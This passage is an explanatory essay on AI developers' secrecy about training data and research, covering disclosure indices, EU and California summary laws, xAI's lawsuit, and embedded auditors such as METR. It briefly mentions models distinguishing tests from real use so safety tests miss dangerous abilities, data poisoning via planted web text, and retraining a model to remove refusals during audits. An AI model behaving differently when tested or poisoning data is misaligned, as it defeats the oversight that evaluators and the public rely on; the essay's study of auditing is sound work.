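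Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. That's plausible, but current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons, including large cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. DeepMind had also shifted from open-ended research towards Google's commercial products, which could have put off scientists regardless of the publication rules.

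Where the leavers went also weakens Zeki's explanation. Over the previous year, 25 percent of them went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI, which also keep much of their work secret. Those people probably weren't looking mainly for freedom to publish. The figures are consistent with secrecy driving some people away, but they don't show how many.

### Results withheld for security

Companies also withhold research they think is dangerous. In March 2026, Google announced that its researchers had found a much more efficient way for a quantum computer to break a common kind of encryption. It kept the method secret because it feared that others would misuse it or quickly develop it further. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that the method needed 1,175 logical qubits, the error-protected units of a quantum computer, while experts had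 expected at least 20 times as many. The largest machine in July 2026 had just under 100.

To convince other scientists, Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that somebody knows something without revealing it. In the classic version, a sceptic sets a series of challenges that a person with the knowledge can always pass. A bluffer with a 50 percent chance of passing each one would have about a one in a million chance of passing 20 in a row.

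A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan showed that Google's proof system could also "prove" false claims, for example that a quantum computer could break the encryption without performing any logical operations. Google corrected the flaw in April, but the company's secret had lasted only a few days.

Google would have had the same reason to hide this method however much training data existed, so the case doesn't support the argument that scarce data makes companies more secretive. It does show that a company can sometimes let outsiders check a claim without revealing the secret behind it. But the check has to be sound, and Ryan's team could test this check only because Google had published it.

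### Publishing research based on company data

Scarce data affects publication more directly when academics need a company's private records. In 2024 a university team wanted to train an AI negotiator on millions of real conversations from an online marketplace. Lawyers spent months arguing over what the researchers could publish, and in its first draft of the agreement the company claimed ownership of all results, software and methods. Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard contract based on the agreement the two sides eventually reached. Bergemann and Ghili work at Yale, and Mekel-Bobrov works at eBay.

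Their contract divides the results according to whether they contain anything learned from the company's data. The academics own and publish the equations, model designs, training code and tests, and any models they trained only on public or simulated data. The company owns every model trained on its records, and the academics may use those models only to run experiments and report the results. In the original agreement, the company had 30 days to check a paper for confidential information and could ask for a delay of up to 90 days to seek a patent. It couldn't block a paper by claiming the methods were secret.

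Gans and colleagues' model helps explain why a company might agree. If competitors can't get the data, publishing the method doesn't help them much. Suppose the paper in the earlier example raised the chance of imitation from 20 percent to only 25 percent. Publishing would then cost the company 3 and still be worth 10 to the scientist, so the company and the scientist would publish even without a patent. Unique data can therefore protect a company much as a patent does, and make it more willing to share its methods.

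Bergemann and colleagues go further and argue that methods alone give a company no competitive advantage. They point out that DeepMind, Google and OpenAI published papers on AlphaGo, PaLM and GPT-3 but kept the trained models private. But all three systems predate ChatGPT, and DeepMind's later delays in publishing suggest that it now considers some methods worth hiding. The contract is likely to suit a marketplace or a hospital, whose main advantage is its records, better than an AI developer that competes on training methods.

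If a company published its method and code but kept the records and the trained model, other researchers could only partly check the paper. They could run the code on different data, but they couldn't repeat the main experiment.

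## Why AI developers say little about their training data

AI developers could be secretive about their training data even if it weren't scarce. They compete for customers, copyright owners sue them over what they trained on, and attackers could misuse some of the details. On this view, scarcity is a minor reason for how much developers hide.

### Measuring the secrecy

The most detailed measure of what AI companies disclose is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four questions cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a company's main model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025.

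That drop exaggerates the change. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, revised 36 and left only 9 unchanged. Some of the revised questions were stricter. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Companies also cooperated less. Fourteen prepared their own reports in 2024 and only seven did in 2025, so the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Those six scored about half as much as the rest, partly because outsiders can't find what a company has never published.

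The mix of companies also changed. Nine companies appeared in both years, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. AI21 Labs slipped slightly, and the other eight lost about 6 points on average, far less than the 17-point drop in the overall average. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged little more than 20, which lowered the overall average.

Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed, and changes in the questions cannot explain this. In 2024, AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI said Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

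The trend is less clear over a longer period. The 2025 average was still about 4 points higher than in 2023, the first year of the index. Of the six companies scored every year, AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google scored higher in 2025 than in 2023, while OpenAI lost 13 points and Meta lost 23. The researchers had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026.

Stanford HAI's AI Index shows a longer decline in one kind of openness, the release of training code. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as came without any. By 2023, developers were withholding the code for most models. In 2025, they withheld it for 80 of 95 models and made it open source for only four. Companies produced more than 90 percent of the 2025 models, so the decline may be partly due to companies taking over from universities, which have less reason to hide code.

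### What developers hide

If scarce data were the main reason for secrecy, developers should hide their data much more carefully than anything else. The 2025 Transparency Index supports this only weakly.

| Topic | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Size, languages, subjects and accessibility of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
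| Where the training data came from | 31% |
| Risks of the model | 32% |
| Size and design of the model | 38% |
| How the company released the model | 69% |

Companies disclosed least about the make-up of their training data, but they disclosed slightly more about where the data came from than about computing power. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact, which a shortage of human text gives them no reason to hide.

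A developer might hide how much computing power it used in training to protect its data, because that figure can help competitors estimate the size of the dataset. Using the earlier formula for training compute, C = 6ND, a competitor that knew a developer had used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with a trillion parameters could calculate that it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Google told Wan and colleagues that it withholds such figures partly because competitors could combine them to learn about its approach. But knowing the size of a dataset doesn't help a competitor obtain it, so this secrecy protects Google's methods more than its supply of data.

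### When the secrecy began

OpenAI described the main sources of GPT-3's training data when it released the model in 2020. In March 2023, it left GPT-4's size, hardware, training method and dataset out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety.

ChatGPT had come out less than four months earlier and had shown how much money was at stake. Public text was still years from running out, and most of the large data licences came later. OpenAI also withheld details of its hardware, which a shortage of data wouldn't explain. This evidence fits rivalry better than scarcity, but it doesn't rule scarcity out. Villalobos and colleagues had warned in 2022 that high-quality text could run out within a few years, and OpenAI may have been planning ahead.

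Copyright suits also can't fully explain the secrecy, because most of the major suits against OpenAI came after GPT-4's release. OpenAI could have seen them coming, but the suits better explain why developers stayed secretive than why they became secretive in the first place.

### Lawsuits, privacy and security

A developer that lists the books it trained on gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit. American law generally lets the owner of a registered work claim at least $750 from an infringer without proving any loss. A developer found to have infringed 100,000 such works would owe at least $75 million. Courts may decide that the training was legal, but the risk alone is a good reason to say nothing. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by one group of authors.

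Developers may be reluctant to name their sources even in court. Meta told a federal court that it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge replied that this seemed "rather fanciful," according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Copyright gives developers less reason to hide data they have paid for, yet IBM was the only company that told Wan and colleagues where its licensed data came from. Confidentiality clauses don't fully explain this, because the researchers generally gave a company the point if it clearly said a contract prevented it from answering. Developers could still be worried about lawsuits, since a full list of licensed sources would show which owners they hadn't paid. But they may also be hiding good suppliers from competitors, as we would expect if scarce data makes firms more secretive.

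Privacy is a good reason not to publish people's emails or chatbot conversations, but it doesn't explain why a developer would hide the number of tokens it trained on or the name of a company that sold it data.

Google gave a security reason for withholding details of its training data. An attacker who knows which websites a developer trains on could plant misleading text there, a technique known as data poisoning. The risk is real for websites that the developer will copy again, but much smaller for an archive it has already bought. Wan and colleagues also note that Google and Anthropic disclosed enough about how they prevent theft of their models to earn a point, though both cite security when withholding details on other questions. This suggests that some disclosures about security do little harm.

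Anthropic's standard answer, which it gave for 27 of the 100 questions, was that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property." Although companies may prefer this explanation to admitting that they fear lawsuits, their behaviour suggests that they do worry about competitors. For example, xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly obtaining its trade secrets through former employees. A judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

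### Why some companies disclose more

All developers face the same shortage of public text, but some disclose much more than others. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, including all 34 points for disclosing its data, computing power and other resources. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of those 34 points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three.

IBM is open about its training data even though processing data is expensive. It estimated that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing. Openness helps IBM win customers because it sells to businesses that want to know whether a model contains pirated material. Companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points for disclosing their resources as other companies. IBM also doesn't compete to build the most capable model, so it may have less to lose if a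 competitor copies its methods.

Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy depends mostly on each company's choices, because industry-wide pressures can't explain such large differences between companies. This is partly right, but the pressures aren't the same for every company. A frontier developer has more to gain from rare expert data than IBM does, so scarcity could produce the same differences if it mainly affected the leading companies.

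The best evidence that scarcity makes developers secretive comes from companies that give their models away. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download the models that Wan and colleagues examined, but disclosed little about the training data beyond its size. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. These developers can't be withholding this information to protect sales of a secret model. They may be protecting their next model or avoiding lawsuits, but they may also think that the data is now worth more than the model.

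A public consortium in Switzerland, by contrast, released a national model together with its data and training code, Mozilla reports. The consortium isn't trying to beat commercial rivals, which again suggests that rivalry is the main reason developers withhold this information.

Scarcity and rivalry also can't be separated completely. Scarce data gives a developer more to protect when it has competitors, but without them it would lose little by naming its suppliers, however scarce the data was. The evidence suggests that rivalry started the secrecy and lawsuits strengthened it, and that scarcity matters mainly for purchased and expert data.

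### How to isolate the effect of scarce data

To test whether scarcity makes developers more secretive, researchers could compare how much they disclose about two kinds of data that carry little risk of a copyright lawsuit. Worked solutions that a developer commissions from experts are scarce and expensive, while synthetic data is almost unlimited. Competitors would like to know about both. If scarcity matters, developers should become more secretive about the expert solutions than about the synthetic data, especially in fields where experts' prices are rising fastest.

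Suppose developers answered 40 percent of questions about synthetic data and 40 percent of those about expert data in one year. Two years later, they answer 30 percent of the questions about synthetic data and 20 percent of those about expert data. Rivalry and other general pressures could explain a 10-point fall in both. The extra 10-point fall for expert data would be a rough estimate of the effect of scarcity, as long as nothing else had changed for expert data alone. A new dispute over how developers treat their contractors, for instance, could also make them answer fewer questions about expert data.

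Neither the Transparency Index nor the AI Index includes such a test. The 2025 Transparency Index does have separate questions on licensed, newly commissioned and synthetic data, so future editions could provide the figures if the questions stay the same.

### Europe's required summaries

Developers are no longer entirely free to choose what they disclose. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model there to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that this includes models released under open-source licences. It describes the template as a "common minimal baseline," and developers may disclose more.

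The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Enforcement for some older models does not start until 2027.

When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group that tracks the summaries, had found 39 of them and thought 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). It later counted 80 summaries and 46 missing (*GPAI Training Transparency*). The share of models with a summary therefore changed little, from 66 to 63 percent, although the lab was also finding more models. The lab cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the Commission's AI Office is investigating whether developers are complying.

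The lab grades the summaries using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). On enforcement day, most summaries got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab concluded that the summaries contained some information but generally too little detail for anyone to act on, and that most developers were trying to "box-tick" their way out of the law. The lab campaigns for more disclosure, so it probably grades strictly. Still, a summary that names only broad types of data would give little help to a copyright owner who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book.

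The template also requires developers to disclose less about licensed data than about some other sources, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template*. As developers buy more private records, more of the data that sets their models apart will be licensed, so a developer could follow the template exactly and still tell the public little about its most valuable data.

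Wan and colleagues expected the European law to make developers more open about their training data, and designed their 2025 questions to match the template. If scores on those questions rise in the next edition while scores on computing power don't, the law is probably the cause.

### California's law and the xAI lawsuit

California passed a similar law, AB 2013, in 2024. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians, including systems released as far back as 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including who supplied or owns the data, roughly how many data points it contains, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and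 whether and why the developer cleaned it. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

The first summaries of training data were very general. OpenAI listed public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and said it began collecting data around 2018. xAI used similarly broad categories. A competitor or an artist would learn nothing from either summary that wasn't already easy to guess.

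xAI nevertheless sued California on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January it added that developers spend a lot of time and money finding high-quality data, as Bloomberg Law reports in *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

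These are some of the clearest statements by an AI developer that good data is scarce and worth hiding. But xAI also had a legal reason to make them, since any company that wants trade secret protection must claim that its information is valuable because it is secret.

xAI has three legal arguments, which Transformer sets out in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. It says the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It also says that revealing its trade secrets would destroy its property, and that the law is too vague to follow.

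The free-speech argument has the widest consequences, and its success depends on how demanding a test the courts apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is narrowly designed to serve it. California wants a more lenient test that makes it much easier for the state to require companies to publish plain facts about their products.

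In March 2026 the district judge, Jesus Bernal, applied a test that falls between the two and refused to block the law while the case continued. Bernal found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit court of appeals heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, and no court has finally ruled on whether the law is constitutional.

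A broad win for xAI could weaken other AI laws too. LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks xAI's reasoning would call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both require developers of advanced models to disclose information about safety. It could even affect rules on financial disclosure. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that the courts would probably side with California. He added that even unsuccessful challenges do harm, because a court can suspend a law for months while models keep improving.

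### Whether a summary gives away a secret

California argues that a summary of training data doesn't reveal any secrets. The law requires only a general description, and the state says xAI hasn't named any trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial list of its sources could show competitors what data to collect.

xAI has a problem similar to Arrow's information paradox, because it can't easily prove in public that a fact is valuable without revealing the fact. Courts regularly accept such evidence in confidence, however, so this is a poor excuse for relying on hypotheticals.

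Still, knowing where to look can save a competitor a lot of money. Suppose only one of 20 possible sources would greatly improve a competitor's model, and each costs $1 million to buy and test. Trying them in random order would take 10.5 attempts on average and cost $10.5 million. If a summary reveals that the useful source is one of five in a particular field, the average cost falls to $3 million, and if the summary names the source, it falls to $1 million. But a phrase as general as "data from partnerships" doesn't narrow the search at all.

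Both sides can therefore be right about different summaries. The summaries developers have published so far reveal almost nothing, while a complete list of suppliers could be very useful to a competitor. At the hearing, appeal judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair because the wording of the 12 topics is open-ended.

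xAI's argument is also stronger for some data than for other data. A competitor gains most from learning about a source that anyone could buy but few have noticed. It gains much less if the seller has promised to deal with only one developer, or if the data comes from the developer's own users. Naming the source therefore does the least harm when the data is truly unique, because competitors can't get it even when they know it exists.

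How a developer selects its data may be a more valuable secret than where it gets the data. Two developers can start with the same web pages and end up with very different models if one has better methods of choosing which pages to keep. California requires developers to explain whether and why they cleaned their data, but a general answer reveals little about how they did it.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that this is the main weakness of the laws. Orr says people can't hold a developer to account unless they know why it chose its data, as well as what the dataset contains. For instance, a crawler might favour older English-language pages from large institutions, and the resulting model could then serve other people badly. Outsiders can't find the cause of such a problem in a list of broad data types. But a developer that published its selection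 rules in detail would give competitors what they most want to copy.

The summaries are also of little use for checking safety tests. A group of AI researchers told the appeals court that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination," which happens when a model's training data includes the test questions, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They are right about the danger, and none of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. But even a summary that met all 12 of California's requirements wouldn't reveal the overlap. Finding it requires a search of the data itself, which a developer could allow in confidence.

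## Can auditors check what the public cannot see?

A developer that won't publish its training data could still let an auditor search it. If auditors do this well, growing secrecy might do the public little harm, because somebody outside the company would know whether its claims were true. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began trying this by giving outside evaluators access to their internal systems and staff.

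### The comparison with bank examiners

Government examiners work inside large banks, read loan files that the public never sees and order changes when they find a problem. They publish few details, partly because a rumour of trouble could start a run on the bank. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this precedent when promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company.

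In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to see sensitive safety information in confidence and publish their conclusions. It explains that some of this information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

Unpublished material has already helped auditors find problems. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, used such material to review Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no," and that the survey was too small and crude to support the report's conclusion. METR still agreed that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research, based on other evidence that included its own tests.

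A later correction, to Anthropic's August risk report, mattered more. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Someone with only the public version could not have compared it with the unpublished estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

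Showing a secret to a few auditors also risks much less than publishing it. In the earlier model of licensing, each person who can see a secret adds a little to the leak rate. Anthropic employs thousands of people, so a handful of evaluators should add very little if their own security is good. But attackers already target evaluators, and one that holds secrets from several rival developers is an unusually attractive target. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that thieves stole a key to some public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses.

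### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor might be able to question a model, inspect its parameters, read documents and interview staff, or search the training data. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) points out that researchers don't agree on which kinds of access are necessary or sufficient. The access an auditor needs depends largely on the claim being checked.

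If a developer says it removed every document about making biological weapons from its data before training, the auditor only wants to know whether it did. Whether the removal makes a model safer is a separate research question.

| Access | What the auditor could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | That the model can give dangerous details | Why it refuses, if it does |
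| Inspecting and retraining the model | Whether knowledge remains behind the refusals | Whether the knowledge came from a dangerous document or from many harmless ones |
| Documents and staff | That the developer ran a filter, and what the filter was designed to remove | What the filter missed |
| Training data | Roughly how many dangerous documents remain | Whether the developer trained the model on this dataset and nothing else |

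Customers can do a version of the first check, but they learn little from a refusal, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Models may also behave differently during tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so safety tests can miss dangerous abilities.

An auditor with the model's parameters can retrain a copy until it stops refusing, then repeat the questions it refused. The auditor can also measure how well the model predicts each word of a passage from a known dangerous document, and of a close paraphrase. If the model does far better on the original, it was probably trained on it. But a model may keep no detectable trace of a document that appeared once among trillions of tokens, so similar scores don't prove that the developer left the document out.

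Even with the data itself, the auditor can't read everything. Imagine a dataset of 10 billion documents. The auditor reads a random million, perhaps with the help of software, and finds none that are dangerous. If a share q of all documents were dangerous, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be

(1 − q)ⁿ,

which falls below 5 percent once q is more than about 3/n. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than three documents in a million are dangerous. That still allows for 30,000 of them.

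A better method is to test the filter. The auditor hides 300 known dangerous documents in a copy of the unfiltered data and asks the developer to rerun the filter on it. If the filter catches all 300, the same formula suggests it misses fewer than 1 percent. If the unfiltered data contained 50,000 such documents, at most about 500 would have survived. This estimate applies only to documents like the ones the auditor planted. The filter might do much worse on a badly scanned page or a text in a less common language.

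The auditor would then need training records and interviews to confirm that the developer used the filtered dataset and that nothing put the information back later. Synthetic data written by an older model, for example, could have reintroduced it by accident. So an auditor with full access to the data but no access to staff could still be fooled.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to claim much less. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim to have audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Before publishing its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. METR's Lucas Sato said the cuts didn't affect the conclusions, and considered such a review reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight.

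In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Some agreements still let the developer veto a review. Anthropic had that power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. The reviewers worked from a single internal document.

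Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at the company, and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

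METR had already been working on its largest assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, from August to October, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Anthropic also provided training metrics, figures on computing power, forecasts and test scores for unreleased models. METR had a lot of access to documents and staff, but it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't repeat the tests itself.

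METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The published part of the evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis is done.

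According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers when its findings depended on redacted material, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

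Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That argument is about research methods, and Anthropic didn't say it was protecting datasets. It would have had the same reason to redact the evidence if human text were unlimited. The clearest case of secrecy limiting an audit in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that scarce data causes such secrecy.

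An auditor can at least check whether redactions are reasonable. METR did this in March for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), after reading the unredacted report. The February risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Letting an outside referee decide what falls into the agreed categories would remove a conflict of interest.

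### Reasons to doubt the auditor

Gyges thinks METR is nothing like a bank examiner, and considers its lack of independence the most serious problem. METR has acknowledged that some of its roughly 35 employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Some of its funding can also be traced to a grant-maker whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, though Gyges concedes that part of this case is suspicion. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its examiner.

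Gyges ranks that last objection as the least important, but it is the hardest to answer. Money may be less of a problem, since METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, and it could presumably survive without Anthropic's help. METR also publicly contradicted Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which a captured auditor would probably have avoided. But Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research, and McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if an evaluator's findings threatened an important product launch.

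Doubts like these reduce the value of a clean report. Suppose readers think there is a 20 percent chance that a developer has a serious safety problem. If the auditor would find and report such a problem 90 percent of the time, and never raises false alarms, a clean report lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If the auditor would report it only half the time, the chance falls to 11 percent, and if only one time in five, to 17 percent. Readers usually can't tell how likely the auditor was to report a problem, because that depends on the scope of the work, the number of staff and what the developer removed.

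A second auditor could settle some doubts by repeating the work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has pointed out that repeating an evaluation may require access to the model's parameters, and that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. In METR's case, another team would also need the redacted evidence, and so Anthropic's permission.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. A bank examiner can compare a bank's books with established accounting rules, but AI developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Researchers have to develop the methods first, and they can't do so if they see only someone else's conclusions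 about the evidence.

Experience in computer security supports Cotra's view. For decades companies tried to protect systems by hiding how they worked, but specialists eventually concluded that systems became safer when many outsiders could look for flaws. Outsiders found the flaw in Google's zero-knowledge proof within days. A small group of evaluators with excellent access may still miss problems that a much larger group with poorer access would notice.

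Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building this capacity. That would help with staffing, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it isn't a disinterested examiner either. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence.

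### OpenAI's assessors and the dismissed researchers

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements to embed METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Having four assessors reduces dependence on any one of them, as long as their scopes overlap. If each studies a different topic, the other three might not notice a mistake by one. Delays matter more here than in banking, because the model may be out of date by the time the public reads the assessment.

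Five weeks earlier, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

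The two accounts differ over what the researchers did and why OpenAI objected, and outsiders can't easily check either one. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the dispute could make employees more careful around auditors. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on interviews, and employees who aren't sure what the rules allow will tend to say less. A developer could reduce this effect by agreeing in writing that staff may answer an assessor's questions without asking permission. Like the redactions at Anthropic, the dispute has no obvious connection to a shortage of human data.

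### Inspectors who don't need permission

Most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary in February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. But under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can now demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents don't show whether a developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole.

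The Act lets the Commission request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. The Commission must protect any trade secrets it sees. A developer that refuses access risks the same fines as one that breaks the rules on public summaries of training data, and the Commission can restrict the sale of its model in Europe.

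This answers the objection that a developer can dismiss its auditor, but it may not be enough to check the claim about biological weapons. The Act's article on evaluations mentions the model and source code but not training data, so a developer might argue that inspectors can't search the data directly. Inspectors could still demand information about it, which would give them the third kind of access in the table but perhaps not the fourth.

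A regulator also needs people who know what to look for. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, so official inspections may draw on the same small group of experts as the voluntary ones. In the United States, Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full assessment. If legislators kept it confidential, they could read the redacted evidence without revealing it to rivals.

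### Searching data without taking a copy

Developers have good reason to hesitate before giving an auditor their training data, because a copy could leak and be impossible to recover. But the auditor may not need a copy. In the simplest arrangement, the auditor writes a search program, the developer runs it on its own computers, and the auditor receives only the result. For the claim about biological weapons, the result might be the number of suspicious documents in each part of the dataset.

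The auditor then has to trust that the developer ran the right program on the right data. A trusted execution environment, the kind of protected computer proposed earlier for selling inventions, lets the auditor verify the program but not the data. It produces a signed record of which program it ran, and any change to the program changes the record. It also hides the search terms from the developer, who then can't remove only the matching documents beforehand.

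Before training, the developer can calculate a hash of the dataset and deposit it with the auditor. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the data. The program that searches the dataset months later recalculates the hash. A match shows that the data hasn't changed since the deposit. It doesn't show that the developer trained on this dataset, so the auditor still needs training records or some way to check part of the training run.

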